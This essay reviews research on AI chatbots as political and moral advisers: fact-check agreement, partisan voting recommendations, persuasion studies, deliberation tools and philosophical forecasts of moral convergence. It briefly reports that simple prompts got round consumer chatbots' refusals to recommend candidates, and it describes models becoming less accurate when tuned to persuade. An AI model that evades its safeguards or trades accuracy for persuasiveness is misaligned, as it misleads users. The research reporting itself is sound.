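AI systems can also agree on a mistake. During the conflict between Israel and Iran in June 2025, a false claim spread that flight-tracking data showed China sending military aid to Iran by cargo plane. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, asked 11 leading chatbots about the claim six days after it appeared, and six repeated it as fact. The Grok and Perplexity accounts on X also confirmed it, so a user who checked one against the other would have felt reassured.

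AI systems can rely on different sources and still reach the same verdicts about facts. *ShareChat* (2025) reports that Grok cited X posts about three times as often as Wikipedia in a large collection of conversations, while Perplexity's sources were more varied. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, He, Horne and Nevo (2026) built two versions of a chatbot on the same model. One could search only left-leaning news sites and was instructed to take a left-leaning outlook, and the other had the right-leaning equivalents. The left version gave the correct verdict on about nine headlines in ten, and the right version on 80% to 91%, depending on the study and on whether the headline was true. Even if their mistakes never coincided, the two must have given the same correct verdict on at least two-thirds of the headlines. Both had to cite fact-checking sites such as Snopes where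 possible, which probably made their verdicts more alike.

### Agreeing on facts and advising different votes

AI systems agree much less about what people should do. Convovo, a research studio led by Tapan Parikh of Cornell University, asked Grok 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol to name one candidate to vote for in each of nearly 500 races in the 2026 US midterm elections. According to IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races*, Grok recommended Republicans in 92% of its answers and GPT recommended Democrats in 97%. They chose the same candidate in fewer than 10% of races.

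The researchers used the developer interface and forbade the models to hedge. The consumer versions of both chatbots declined to answer the same question, although Parikh said that simple prompts got round this. The method therefore exposes differences that a refusal would hide, though its results don't reliably show what an ordinary user would see.

Some of the difference came from what each model looked up. GPT searched more often for candidates' positions on healthcare and abortion, and Grok for their positions on immigration, taxes, crime and energy. UA.News' *Grok chose Republicans in 92% of responses, while GPT chose Democrats* reports a smaller test on 30 races with web search turned off. GPT still chose the Democrat in 24 of them, while Grok made no choice in 27. Parikh suggested that GPT's preference came from the model itself and Grok's largely from its searches and sources.

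Two AI advisers could make no factual errors, agree with everything in each other's reports, and still lead the people they advise to vote for opposite candidates, because one reported on abortion and the other on crime. A voter who cares about both issues would need both reports.

Reference works can differ in the same way. Koch and Posztos (2026), in *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*, compared biographies of 1,614 American politicians on Wikipedia, which volunteers edit, and Grokipedia, which xAI's model writes. For nine in ten Republicans but only about half of Democrats, the Grokipedia version read as if a more conservative author had written it. The researchers warn that other AI systems consult such works, so a slant in one could spread to advisers that seem independent.

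Differences between systems are sometimes smaller. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026) examined six chatbots on issues from the 2026 Swedish election. Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini and Mistral took fairly similar positions. GPT differed mainly in being more neutral, and Grok differed from the others on several questions about migration, crime and gender.

Two people using the same system may also get different answers. In CITP Blog's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), 160 Americans asked their own ChatGPT accounts the same election questions, with its memory of their earlier conversations turned on and off. With memory on, the answers leaned towards the user's own party, but the shift was tiny, about a tenth of a standard deviation, and the results are preliminary. ChatGPT almost never recommended a candidate, and its answers differed in what they emphasised.

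### Who asks which chatbot

Differences between advisers would matter more if each side used its own. This seems to be happening on X. *@Grok Is This True?* reports that people who asked Grok for fact-checks were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, while those who asked Perplexity were much more likely to be Democrats. When He and colleagues let people choose between their two partisan chatbots, 88.8% of liberals chose the left-leaning one and 64.2% of conservatives chose the right-leaning one. The experiment offered no neutral chatbot, so it could not show how many people would have preferred one.

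The split is hard to find in the wider population. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) report in *Americans and AI 2026* that 49% of Republicans and 50% of Democrats use chatbots, counting people who lean towards each party. Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* reports that 44% of adults use ChatGPT, 8% use Grok and 6% use Claude. *The right tool for the right job*, a survey by the market-research firm EMI Research Solutions, found that 29% of Republicans and 26% of Democrats used ChatGPT for research. So most Americans who use a chatbot use ChatGPT, whatever their politics.

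Views of AI companies may be becoming more partisan. Axios (2026) reports that OpenAI's reputation score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and is now 12 points higher. Many people in both parties are also uncomfortable with political advice from AI. In Verasight's March 2026 poll, *Views on AI in elections*, 59% of Republicans, 63% of Democrats and 67% of independents were not comfortable using a chatbot to help them decide how to vote.

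### Changing beliefs about conspiracies

People who believe conspiracy theories have a reputation for ignoring evidence, so they are a hard test of whether facts from an AI can change people's minds. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand published an experiment with 2,190 Americans who believed such a theory. Each participant described the theory and their evidence for it in their own words. Some then had a three-round conversation with GPT-4 Turbo, which the researchers had instructed to argue against the theory. Others talked with it about an unrelated topic.

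The conversations about the theory reduced belief in it by about 20% on average, and the effect persisted two months later. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the AI's claims and judged one misleading and the rest true. A 20% fall would take someone who was 80% sure of a theory down to 64%, which is a big change for a short conversation but leaves them still believing the theory. Whether such a change would affect a moral position depends on how close the person was to changing sides.

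In 2025 the same researchers varied the AI's instructions and found that the conversations still reduced belief under most of them, but not when the AI had to persuade people without facts or evidence. Also in 2025, Esther Boissin and colleagues told some of 955 participants that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to a human expert. Belief fell about as much in both groups, so the effect does not depend on a special respect for machines. It might still depend on respect for experts, since both groups thought their source was well informed.

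Both results suggest that facts are what persuade people. But facts, or claims that sound like them, can push people in either direction. He and colleagues cite a 2026 preprint by Costello and others which found that language models were "as effective at increasing conspiracy belief as decreasing it". Participants were unsure about a conspiracy theory, and the AI argued for or against it. Instructing the AI to use only accurate information greatly reduced its ability to promote conspiracy theories. This is encouraging for honest advisers, but the study also shows that a person who changes their mind after talking to an AI has not necessarily moved towards the truth.

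### Trusting a chatbot that is wrong

He and colleagues measured this by having 705 participants rate their trust in ordinary political headlines on a five-point scale, ask a chatbot about them and then rate them again. In one study participants used both a left-leaning and a right-leaning chatbot, and in the other they chose one. The figures below are average changes in trust.

| Headline | Chatbot's verdict | Used both chatbots | Chose a chatbot |
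|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True | False | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| False | False | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False | True | +0.45 | +0.27 |

When a chatbot wrongly rejected a true headline, people's trust in the headline fell by about as much as it rose when the chatbot was right. Chatbot mistakes about false headlines misled people less, perhaps because some of these headlines looked implausible. The chatbots were wrong about only a small share of headlines, so the estimates of how their mistakes affected people are less certain than the other figures.

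A chatbot's politics made little difference. People moved towards its verdict even when they thought it leaned the other way, though it was then somewhat less able to raise their trust in true headlines that also went against their own politics. This is more encouraging for AI advisers than the 1979 experiment by Lord, Ross and Lepper might suggest. In that experiment, students with opposite views of capital punishment each praised the study that supported their own view.

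Brand names may matter more than slant. In an experiment with 1,592 Americans, Renault and colleagues found that AI fact-checks changed beliefs about as much as professional ones do. But when participants knew a fact-check came from Grok, Republicans and Democrats responded differently, which did not happen with Perplexity. Participants in He and colleagues' study saw lists of news outlets, not a brand they already had feelings about. If Grok told a Democrat and a Republican the same thing, they might well end up believing different things.

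### More persuasive and less accurate

In late 2025, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues published the largest study of what makes an AI persuasive. Nearly 77,000 British adults talked with 19 language models about 707 political issues. The researchers varied each model's size, its instructions, how far it tailored its arguments to the individual, and the further training it received after its initial training on text. Size and tailoring mattered less than most people had feared. The further training raised persuasiveness by up to 51%, and instructions raised it by up to 27%. The most effective instruction was to fill the conversation with facts and evidence.

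The researchers also checked more than 460,000 of the models' claims and found that the methods that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. When one version of GPT-4o was told to concentrate on information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. A model that has to supply many facts quickly seems to run out of accurate ones, and people in a short conversation cannot check them all. These results do not mean that falsehoods persuade better than truths.

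A company that trained an adviser to be as convincing as possible would therefore probably get a worse adviser. That adviser might persuade the two sides of a dispute of different things, because its inaccurate claims could vary between conversations.

In the June 2026 preprint *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues reported that AI did better than champion debaters and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations. Giving money is closer to acting on a moral view than changing a survey answer is. But donors may already have thought the cause was good and only needed to be asked in the right way, so the result doesn't show that anyone's values changed.

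### Corrected beliefs and unchanged policies

Before chatbots were good enough to use, economists had studied whether changing people's beliefs changes the policies they support. In 2015 Ilyana Kuziemko, Michael Norton, Emmanuel Saez and Stefanie Stantcheva published experiments in which Americans received interactive, personalised information about income inequality, such as where their household's income stood in the national distribution. The information had a large effect on how serious a problem people thought inequality was, but it hardly changed their support for most of the taxes and transfers that would reduce it.

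The estate tax was an exception. Support for it doubled when the researchers told people how few of those who die leave enough to owe it. Many opponents had evidently objected because they mistakenly thought families like their own would owe it. By the fixed-facts test, that part of the dispute was factual.

The other results are harder to interpret. A person can think inequality is a serious problem and still believe taxing the rich is unfair, which would be a disagreement about values with people who want higher taxes. But the researchers found that low trust in government was part of the explanation. Someone who expects officials to waste the money has a factual reason to oppose a tax, and information about inequality doesn't address it. An adviser that also discussed how well particular programmes work might have had more success.

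Alberto Alesina, Armando Miano and Stantcheva ran a similar study of immigration, surveying more than 20,000 people in France, Germany, Italy, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States. People in every country greatly overestimated the number of immigrants. In the United States, the average guess was 36% of the population, while legal immigrants made up about 10%. People also thought immigrants were poorer, less educated and more culturally distant than they were. Asking people about immigrants before asking about redistribution made them support less redistribution.

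The researchers gave randomly chosen groups the true number of immigrants, their true origins, or an account of a day in the life of a very hard-working immigrant. Learning the number or the origins did not raise support for redistribution. The account raised it somewhat, but not enough to offset the drop caused by getting people to think about immigrants in detail.

People's views did not seem to depend on how many immigrants they thought there were, even though that was the fact they got most wrong. Their views depended more on whether they thought immigrants work hard. Employment statistics could correct some mistakes about how hard immigrants work, but respondents who accept the same statistics may still disagree about how hard someone must work to deserve help, or whether a newcomer has the same claim to help as a citizen.

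People could not raise an objection and get an answer in either experiment. They can with an AI adviser, and the research on conspiracy theories suggests that this makes the adviser more convincing. That should help when people don't believe a correction. It will probably help less when they believe the correction but think it is irrelevant, as many of the Americans who became worried about inequality seem to have done.

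### Facts, arguments or deference

Some experiments have tested whether talking with an AI changes people's positions as well as their beliefs. In late 2025 Hause Lin and colleagues published a study in which chatbots argued for candidates in American, Canadian and Polish elections, and for or against a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. The conversations strongly affected support for the measure, which raises a question that is at least partly moral. The chatbots persuaded people mainly with facts and evidence, and were much less persuasive when the researchers prevented them from using either.

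The people who changed sides had not necessarily been misinformed, since a chatbot arguing for one side selects facts that help that side. A voter who hears five good points for legalising psychedelics may have believed nothing false beforehand, and five good points against it might have moved her back. The fixed-facts test would need participants who have heard the whole case from both sides and agree on the facts.

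Other changes in moral judgment have little to do with facts. In a 2023 study by Sebastian Krügel, Andreas Ostermaier and Matthias Uhl, people read advice from ChatGPT and then judged whether it was right to sacrifice one life to save five. ChatGPT's advice sometimes favored the sacrifice and sometimes opposed it, and people's judgments tended to follow whichever advice they had read. Participants also underestimated how much the advice had influenced them. It could not have corrected a factual belief, because participants already knew the consequences from the dilemma.

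That left open whether people were responding to ChatGPT's arguments or just following its advice. In a follow-up released in 2025, the same researchers gave some people advice with reasons and others only the recommendation. The bare recommendation worked as well as the reasoned advice, including when people thought it came from a human moral adviser. The researchers concluded that advice offers people an easy way out of a dilemma. This looks like deference, but people rarely have a settled view about such dilemmas, and they would probably defer less on abortion or the death penalty.

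Political questions may fall in between. Jillian Fisher of the University of Washington studied how a biased chatbot affects its users. In The Western Journal's *Washington Post Investigates AI Bias, Finds Every Major Chatbot Is Liberal*, she describes strong evidence that people "were more likely to mirror the model's bias" after a few interactions, regardless of their party. They may have learned something, found an argument convincing, or gone along with a chatbot that sounded confident.

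Researchers cannot tell from a rating scale alone why someone's view changed. In *Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?*, Hohnen-Ford, Chen and colleagues (2026) give the example of someone who moves from 7 to 4 on a scale about immigration after talking to an AI. She may have reconsidered, been tired, or deferred to something that sounded authoritative. They criticise researchers who count any such move to the middle as a success, since the person may only hold her view less firmly and understand it no better.

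In a better study, researchers would ask participants what they now believe, whether they would keep their new positions if those beliefs turned out to be false, and, a month later, whether they can defend those positions. They would also compare these participants with people who got the same recommendation without reasons. If the recommendation alone changed people's positions as much as the full conversation did, deference would be the most likely explanation. If only the facts changed their positions, the adviser would have removed a factual disagreement.

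The effect of unanimous advisers would depend on why people change their moral positions. If people change them because of facts, advisers that agree on the facts could bring some people together without making any moral recommendation. If people change them by deferring to the advisers, the advisers would also have to make the same recommendation. The resulting agreement might be wide, but it could disappear as soon as one adviser recommended something else.

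People may also disagree less than they think, and an AI could correct that mistake without discussing who is right. In the experiment reported in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), GPT-4.1 played a discussion partner with values typical of a political party. Its instructions stated that people overestimate how much they agree with their own party and underestimate how much they agree with the other. A Democrat who meets a Republican in favour of action on climate change learns something about Republicans, and may become less hostile to them without changing any of her opinions.

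### A machine that drafts group statements

The Habermas Machine is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that fair discussion among equals makes collective decisions legitimate. Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind described it in *Science* in 2024. Each member of a small group writes down their opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age. A language model drafts several statements that might represent the whole group, and a second model predicts how each member would rank them. The group sees the draft that wins a simulated vote, members write criticisms of it, and the system produces a revised statement.

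More than 5,000 people in the United Kingdom took part in the tests. They preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and groups were less divided afterwards. Hohnen-Ford and colleagues credit the system with aiming for a statement that the group endorses and that takes account of its minority, instead of pushing everyone towards the midpoint.

The machine does not check facts, so it tests something different from advisers that settle them. Its statements are more like the equal weights that Denver's policymakers accepted when choosing police bullets, in that people with different views can all accept them. Ruth and Martin, who disagreed about letting doctors end the life of a patient who asks for it, could both endorse a statement that no law should leave elderly patients open to pressure from their relatives. They would have found common ground but would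 still vote on opposite sides. On a question that allows a compromise, such as how generous a benefit should be, a shared statement could bring people much closer to a decision.

### A partner for disagreement

CONSIDER, a prototype from the University of Oxford, does not aim at agreement. Hohnen-Ford and colleagues designed it for disputes over issues such as abortion, immigration and war, which they think often come down to conflicts between coherent values. They draw on John Stuart Mill's argument that people who never face serious opposition end up holding their beliefs as "dead dogma".

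A user first chooses a specific question, and one AI agent asks what she believes, why, and how strongly. It writes a summary that she can correct. A second agent then creates an opponent with stable values, commitments it will not give up, and a main reason for rejecting her position. Defining the opponent in advance is meant to stop the AI from gradually giving in or simply reversing whatever she said. A third agent argues as this opponent and tries to locate the disagreement, separating disputes about cause and effect from conflicts over which moral commitment should come first. Finally, the system gives her an analysis of where the two sides agreed and differed.

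This is close to running the fixed-facts test in conversation. CONSIDER cannot search for evidence, so its developers told it to explore users' factual claims conditionally, without necessarily disputing them. It might ask Ruth whether she would still oppose the law if safeguards prevented nearly all cases of pressure. If she said yes, her answer would show that her objection was not mainly about pressure. If she said no, she could ask an adviser that can search for evidence about what happened in places with such a law.

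Nobody has yet tested whether CONSIDER clarifies people's values. Sixteen experts tried it in February 2026, and the developers list the risks that came up. Users might prefer arguing with an AI to arguing with people, or gradually adopt the system's description of their values as their own. Arguing against views that are part of people's identity might also strengthen those views. Guess and Coppock found no such backlash in experiments where people read evidence against their views, but a sustained challenge to people's values may affect them differently.

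### Advisers that share a person's reasons or conclusions

In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) tested whether people prefer an AI adviser that agrees with their decision for reasons they reject, or one that shares their reasons but recommends the opposite. They measured the values of 121 people in the United States and Britain with a standard questionnaire, then showed them eight everyday dilemmas with replies from three AI advisers.

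In one dilemma, the user must choose between a close friend's birthday party and preparing for a presentation at work. The researchers assumed that a user who ranks caring for others above achievement has values that favour the party. One adviser told her to go because being there shows that she cares. Another told her to go because it would strengthen her reputation. The third told her to stay at home because caring for a friend also means not exhausting oneself.

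When people chose which adviser to ask, 40% of the time they picked the one that shared their reasons but recommended the other decision. They picked the one that matched both 31% of the time and the one that matched only the decision 29% of the time. The researchers suggest that people may want an alternative that addresses what they care about.

A less interesting explanation is that the researchers inferred each person's favoured decision from her questionnaire rather than using what she would actually have done. A woman who values her friends highly may still want to stay at home and prepare. The adviser classed as contradicting her would then have been the only one to share both her reasons and her decision.

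The study does show that the same value can support opposite decisions. Its dilemmas were written so that either value could support either choice, and independent annotators could usually tell which value and which choice each reply favoured. So two people who agree on all the facts about the party, and who both rank caring for others first, can still reach opposite conclusions by applying that value differently.

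People also became warier as the advisers' role grew. They chose no adviser in 12% of cases when it would only be consulted, 27% when it would draft a message for them to review, and 38% when it would act for them. Those with the strongest preference for one value over another were the most reluctant. For consulting, the third of participants with the weakest preferences chose no adviser in 5% of cases, compared with 17% for the third with the strongest. For drafting, the figures were 16% and 41%. If the same holds for politics, the people with the firmest moral views would be the least likely to ask an AI adviser.

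## Advisers far more capable than people: two forecasts of moral agreement

When a chatbot corrects someone's belief today, it mostly passes on what other people already know. A far more capable adviser might answer questions that nobody has answered, such as which animals are conscious, and might follow a moral argument further than any person has. Some writers expect such advisers to end nearly all moral disagreement, while others expect most of it to survive or even grow. Nobody can test these forecasts yet, so they rest on arguments and some evidence about how thinking hard affects people's moral views.

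### What people would want if they knew more

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made an early proposal for using a machine this way in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). He supposed that engineers could build a superintelligence that reliably pursued the goal they gave it, and asked what the goal should be. He proposed that the machine should work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish to be, and then act where those wishes agreed. He did not want the engineers to choose a list of moral principles instead, because they might choose badly. Slavery once seemed normal to many people, and later generations may be as shocked by something people do now as people now are by slavery.

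Yudkowsky starts with a man who wants a diamond and has to choose between two boxes. The man guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B, so in one sense he wants box B. This is a factual correction, like those in the fixed-facts test. In another case, a man plans to kill someone called Steve and explains that Steve hurts people and has to be stopped. In fact he hates Steve and has made up the explanation, although he also believes that hatred is never a good reason to kill. Yudkowsky thinks that with less hatred this man would be horrified by his plan, so helping him does not include killing Steve. The man could change his mind by becoming more like the person he wants to be, without learning anything new about Steve.

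Philosophers often discuss a similar idea called idealised reflection, which concerns what a person would conclude with full information, no reasoning errors and ample time. After such reflection, Ruth and Martin might agree about euthanasia even if they still disagreed after seeing statistics about safeguards, or each might become surer of their original view.

Yudkowsky's proposal needs a good deal of agreement, but he did not assume that people would agree about everything. He thought that a strong, settled wish of 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, confused wish of 60%. He also wanted the machine to need more agreement to steer people towards a particular future than to stop something. For example, if people's distant future selves would probably prize cheesecake for reasons that nobody alive can follow, the machine should not fill everyone's life with cheesecake, but it should perhaps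 stop people from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. If people's wishes were too chaotic to predict, he wanted it to shut down safely.

He soon revised part of this because he worried that such demanding rules would make a bad starting arrangement too hard to change. He also called it "quite unlikely" that there was a single grand theory of morality for everyone to find. So he hoped more for overlap between people's wishes than for full moral convergence, in which people with different starting views come to hold the same one. If reflection led people in very different directions, the machine would have little to do.

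### Discoveries that might settle moral disputes

Michael Dickens is more optimistic in *Notes on the possibility of moral progress* (2026), an essay on the blog Philosophical Multicore. He expects that people will eventually resolve almost all moral disagreements purely by discovering facts. He accepts that facts alone cannot fully determine what anyone ought to do, but he thinks most disputes that look like clashes of basic values are not.

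Most of the facts he means are about minds. Nobody knows how to compare one person's pain with another's, or a person's with a chicken's. Dickens suspects there is a right comparison that researchers could discover, at least if they first solved the "hard problem" of consciousness, which is to explain why physical processes in a brain come with any experience at all. He also thinks there is a fact about whether two identical copies of a mind have twice as much experience as one. The answer would matter a great deal if people could copy minds on computers.

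Dickens thinks that discoveries about personal identity could rule out whole moral theories. On a "person-affecting" view, an outcome can be better only if it is better for someone, so creating a happy person is not a benefit in the way that making an existing person happy is. He argues that this view fails if no deep fact makes you the same person as your future self, because changing someone's future would then amount to creating new moments of experience, as creating a new person does.

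The argument needs a value premise as well as the discovery. A person could accept that identity is only the continuation of memory and character over time and still care specially about people who already exist. Parents do not need a metaphysical theory to care more about their own child than about a child they might have had. Dickens allows that person-affecting views may be salvageable, but thinks this too depends on the facts.

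His example of negative utilitarianism is more persuasive. Classical utilitarians give equal weight to happiness and suffering, whereas negative utilitarians give more to suffering. Dickens guesses that people are drawn to the negative view because the worst human suffering is far more intense than the greatest happiness. Suppose advisers established that an hour of the worst pain is 100 times as intense as an hour of the greatest joy. A person who had always wanted 100 hours of joy to make up for one hour of that pain would find that she had been a classical utilitarian all along. Someone who still wanted 1,000 hours would have a real value disagreement with her. But researchers may only be able to compare pain with joy by asking how much of one people would accept in return for the other. In that case, the disagreement about values would become a disagreement about how the intensities of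 pain and joy compare.

Dickens also expects some disputes to end because people discover that their views are inconsistent. Many people would rather give money to help one identified person than a larger, anonymous group. He imagines offering Alice a choice between helping one named person and helping that same person plus several others, without naming any of them. He thinks she would surely choose the second. Her preference for the named person then looks like a reaction to the name, and she would probably give it up if she noticed this.

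### What facts would leave open

Dickens lists four of his own moral beliefs that he cannot imagine any investigation confirming or refuting:

- Pleasant experiences are good and suffering is bad.
- Nothing except experiences is good or bad in itself.
- Other people's experiences matter, not just one's own.
- Everyone's experiences matter equally, whoever has them and whatever species they belong to.

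He considers the first and third uncontroversial, but he sees no way to resolve disagreements about the second and fourth. These two beliefs bear on many moral questions. People who think that a forest matters for its own sake reject the second. People who put their own children, country or species first reject the fourth, as do economists who discount the welfare of future people just because they come later. So the list is hard to reconcile with the claim that facts would end *almost all* moral disagreement.

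In an invented dispute about caged hens, advisers agree that a year in a cage is a tenth as bad for a hen as a year of similar confinement would be for a person. A law would spare 1,000 hens a year in a cage, but by raising food prices it would do people as much harm as five years of such confinement would do to one person. Someone who counts all suffering equally compares a benefit of 100 with a harm of 5 and supports the law. Someone who gives a hen's suffering a fiftieth of the weight of equal human suffering compares 2 with 5 and opposes it. As with Ann and Ben's life-saving policy, whether the facts end the dispute depends on what they turn out to be. If cages were half as bad for hens as for people, both would support the law.

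Some readers in the online discussion of *Notes on the possibility of moral progress* shared his optimism. One added past cases in which facts probably helped. The theory of evolution showed that people and animals do not differ in kind, and medicine showed that diseases are not divine punishments. The commenter also thought that a deliberate period of reflection might bring useful progress within 20 to 50 years. In a reply, someone who seems to be Dickens called it plausible that humanity would "solve ethics" within 50 to 100 years even without AI as capable as people, though society might take much longer to catch up with its philosophers.

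Others objected that he had left out most of the disagreement. One pointed out that many versions of deontology hold that some acts are wrong no matter how much people benefit from them. A strict deontologist might ban factory farming if chickens suffer at all, while a utilitarian would want to know how much they suffer. Dickens answered that both need facts about chickens, which is true, but they could still reach opposite verdicts after learning the same facts. Another reader rejected even the claim that pleasure is good. He said that if someone fooled him into thinking the world was as he wanted it, he would enjoy himself just as much, but being fooled would still be bad.

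### Why present agreement may not last

A year earlier, Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by Fin Moorhouse and the philosopher William MacAskill, had argued against forecasts of this sort. It asks whether most people with power would come to understand what makes the future good and want to bring it about. Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that much moral disagreement is really about facts, and give euthanasia as an example. They also accept that people with very different worldviews already agree on the value of health, wealth and freedom, but they doubt this shows that people share the same underlying values.

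Their first reason is that health, wealth and freedom are useful for almost any purpose. A hedonist, who thinks a life goes well when it contains pleasure and little pain, values health because sick people suffer. Someone who thinks a life goes well when people get what they want values health because sickness stops people from doing what they want. Neither values health for its own sake. They would back the same hospital but might stop agreeing once everyone was healthy and they had to decide what to do next.

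People are also under pressure to conform. The Mormon church once endorsed polygamy, but in 1890, after years of pressure from the US government, its president announced a revelation against it, and most Mormons now disapprove. Britain pressed other countries to give up the slave trade. Such agreement can be sincere a few generations later, as it is among Mormons, so pressure does remove some moral disagreement. But agreement reached this way does not show that people would hold the same view if they were free to think for themselves. Very capable AI may also reduce the pressure by making people less dependent on one another.

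Moorhouse and MacAskill add that people have done very little moral reflection so far. Two people who start from the same spot and walk 10 metres will still be close together, whichever way they go, but after 100 miles they may be far apart. If their directions differ by 5 degrees, they will be less than a metre apart after 10 metres and nearly 9 miles apart after 100 miles. This assumes that nothing draws the walkers together. People climbing the same mountain from different sides get closer as they go up, and Dickens in effect thinks that moral reflection is like that. The walking analogy explains how present agreement could mislead, but it can't show whether further reflection would bring people's moral views closer together or move them further apart.

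Optimists can also point to history, since views on slavery, democracy and the treatment of women have improved and become more alike in much of the world. Moorhouse and MacAskill reply that people whose values come from the modern world will naturally think history has moved in the right direction. They also suggest explanations for the trend that would give little reason to expect it to continue. Liberal values may have spread because of who won particular wars, because they suit industrial economies, or because countries that trade need to get along. Many past reforms also happened because the people who were wronged protested and organised. People kill about 200 million chickens a day, but chickens cannot protest or organise, and neither could a digital mind designed never to complain.

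Moorhouse and MacAskill's last reason is that a moral view has many details to fill in, which they call "free parameters". Two people who both become classical utilitarians still have to agree on what happiness is, which kinds of brain or computer produce it most efficiently, and which experiences are best, including ones nobody has had yet. People with other theories have to decide which things besides welfare matter and how much of one good makes up for the loss of another. Moorhouse and MacAskill see no reason why people who begin with different intuitions should answer all these questions the same way.

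This is a good argument against expecting exact agreement, but people rarely need it. Two utilitarians who disagree about the best possible experience can still agree on a law about pain relief for the dying. Moorhouse and MacAskill need exact agreement because they assume that only a narrow range of futures would be nearly as good as possible, so a small difference in values could mean losing most of what a person cares about. How much free parameters matter depends on how much people can do.

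### The same values with more power

Nora is a hedonist, and Peter thinks that a life goes well when people get what they want. They have the same budget for improving people's lives. Both do best by spending the first 10 units on health, where each unit adds one point of pleasure and one point of desire satisfaction. Once all illness is cured, Nora spends the rest on making people blissful. Each unit adds a point of pleasure but takes away half a point of desire satisfaction, because blissful people stop pursuing what they used to care about. Peter spends the rest on helping people achieve their goals. Each unit adds a point of desire satisfaction but takes away half a point of pleasure, because difficult goals are often unpleasant to pursue.

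| Units to spend | What each one's own plan is worth to them | What the other's plan is worth to them |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 20 | 20 | 5 |
| 100 | 100 | −35 |

With 10 units or fewer, Nora and Peter choose the same plan, and an observer might well conclude that they have the same values. With 20 units, each thinks the other's plan is worth only a quarter as much as their own. With 100, each thinks the other's plan is worse than doing nothing. The extra units let them act on a difference in values that they had all along, and neither has made a mistake about the facts.

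The numbers rest on the assumption that bliss and achievement interfere with each other. If a life could be full of both, Nora and Peter would have much less to argue about. But Moorhouse and MacAskill expect the hedonist's ideal life to end up resembling one undifferentiated state of bliss, with few wishes left to satisfy.

A similar dispute already exists. A woman writes, while she is well, that she would not want treatment to prolong her life if she had severe dementia. Years later she has dementia, has forgotten what she wrote, and seems content. If she gets pneumonia, a hedonist will probably want to treat her, and someone who gives priority to her considered wishes may not. A century ago, before antibiotics, doctors often had no effective treatment for pneumonia.

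### With moral truth and without it

Moorhouse and MacAskill's main argument is that full agreement on the right values, with the motivation to act on them, is unlikely whether or not moral realism is true. Moral realism is the view that there are moral truths that do not depend on what anyone thinks or wants.

If realism is true, capable advisers might lead people with very different starting points to the same moral beliefs. But the moral truth would probably strike most people as strange, and it might require things they do not want to do. Some philosophers, called internalists, hold that believing an act is wrong necessarily gives a person some motive to avoid it. If they are right, people might prefer not to learn what morality requires, as some people prefer not to hear how much they ought to give to charity. Externalists think a person can believe an act is wrong and not care, so everyone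 might agree on how much they ought to give to charity and still not give it.

If anti-realism is true, there may be no single right view for people to find. Moorhouse and MacAskill concentrate on subjectivism, on which what is right depends on a person's own preferences, or on what she would prefer after idealised reflection. People now have very different preferences, so reflection would have to bring them together. It might do so if there were one correct way to reflect, but subjectivists doubt that kind of objective standard. If people instead choose how to reflect, they may choose differently. Some may trust their first reactions to particular cases, while others give up any reaction that does not fit a simple principle. They may also differ in whether they accept an argument's conclusion when it is far from their starting views.

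For readers who find talk of moral truth confusing, Forethought also asks whether aliens and AI systems would come to share human moral views under good conditions. Moorhouse and MacAskill think it more likely that nearly everyone would diverge, or that something about the world would lead very different minds to agree, than that humans would agree only with one another. Human preferences seem to them too vague to lead everyone to the same precise view.

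If moral realism is true, the outlook is less discouraging for people who sincerely want to act ethically, because Moorhouse and MacAskill's objection in that case is mostly about motivation. A person who wants to know what she owes to strangers will not avoid finding out. The more serious doubt is whether advisers could discover moral truths, or show that they had. An adviser can test a forecast against what happens, but there is no similar test for a claim about what people owe to strangers.

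### Philosophers who share the facts

Philosophers have spent more time on these questions than almost anyone, so their opinions give some idea of what reflection does. In 2020 David Bourget and David Chalmers ran the PhilPapers Survey. They invited 7,685 philosophers, mostly at English-speaking universities, and 1,785 replied. Several questions specify the facts. In the trolley problem, a respondent knows that diverting the trolley, or pushing a man off a footbridge in front of it, will kill one person and save five. Another question asks about the experience machine, which would give a person a lifetime of pleasant illusions. The table gives the shares who accepted or leaned towards each answer. The last column is the chance that two philosophers picked at random would disagree, counting only those who took one of the two sides.

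| Question | Yes | No | Chance that two disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divert the trolley? | 63% | 13% | 28% |
| Push the man? | 22% | 56% | 40% |
| Enter the experience machine? | 13% | 77% | 25% |
| Is capital punishment permissible? | 18% | 75% | 31% |
| Is eating meat permissible in ordinary circumstances? | 48% | 45% | 50% |

Philosophers disagree even when nobody can dispute the consequences. On the footbridge case they are nearly as divided as the American public is about the death penalty, where the same calculation on Pew's figures gives 44%. Among the three main families of moral theory, about a third of philosophers favour deontology, about a third favour consequentialism, which judges acts by their results, and slightly more than a third favour virtue ethics, which starts from good character. About 62% are moral realists, so most philosophers think there is a moral truth, but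 they have not agreed on what it is.

Philosophers agree more about some practical questions than about theory. For instance, three-quarters of them oppose capital punishment, while two-thirds of Americans support it. Reflection may partly explain this agreement, but philosophers also differ from the public in other ways. Two-thirds are atheists, and academics tend to be on the political left. The kind of people who become philosophers could also explain the agreement.

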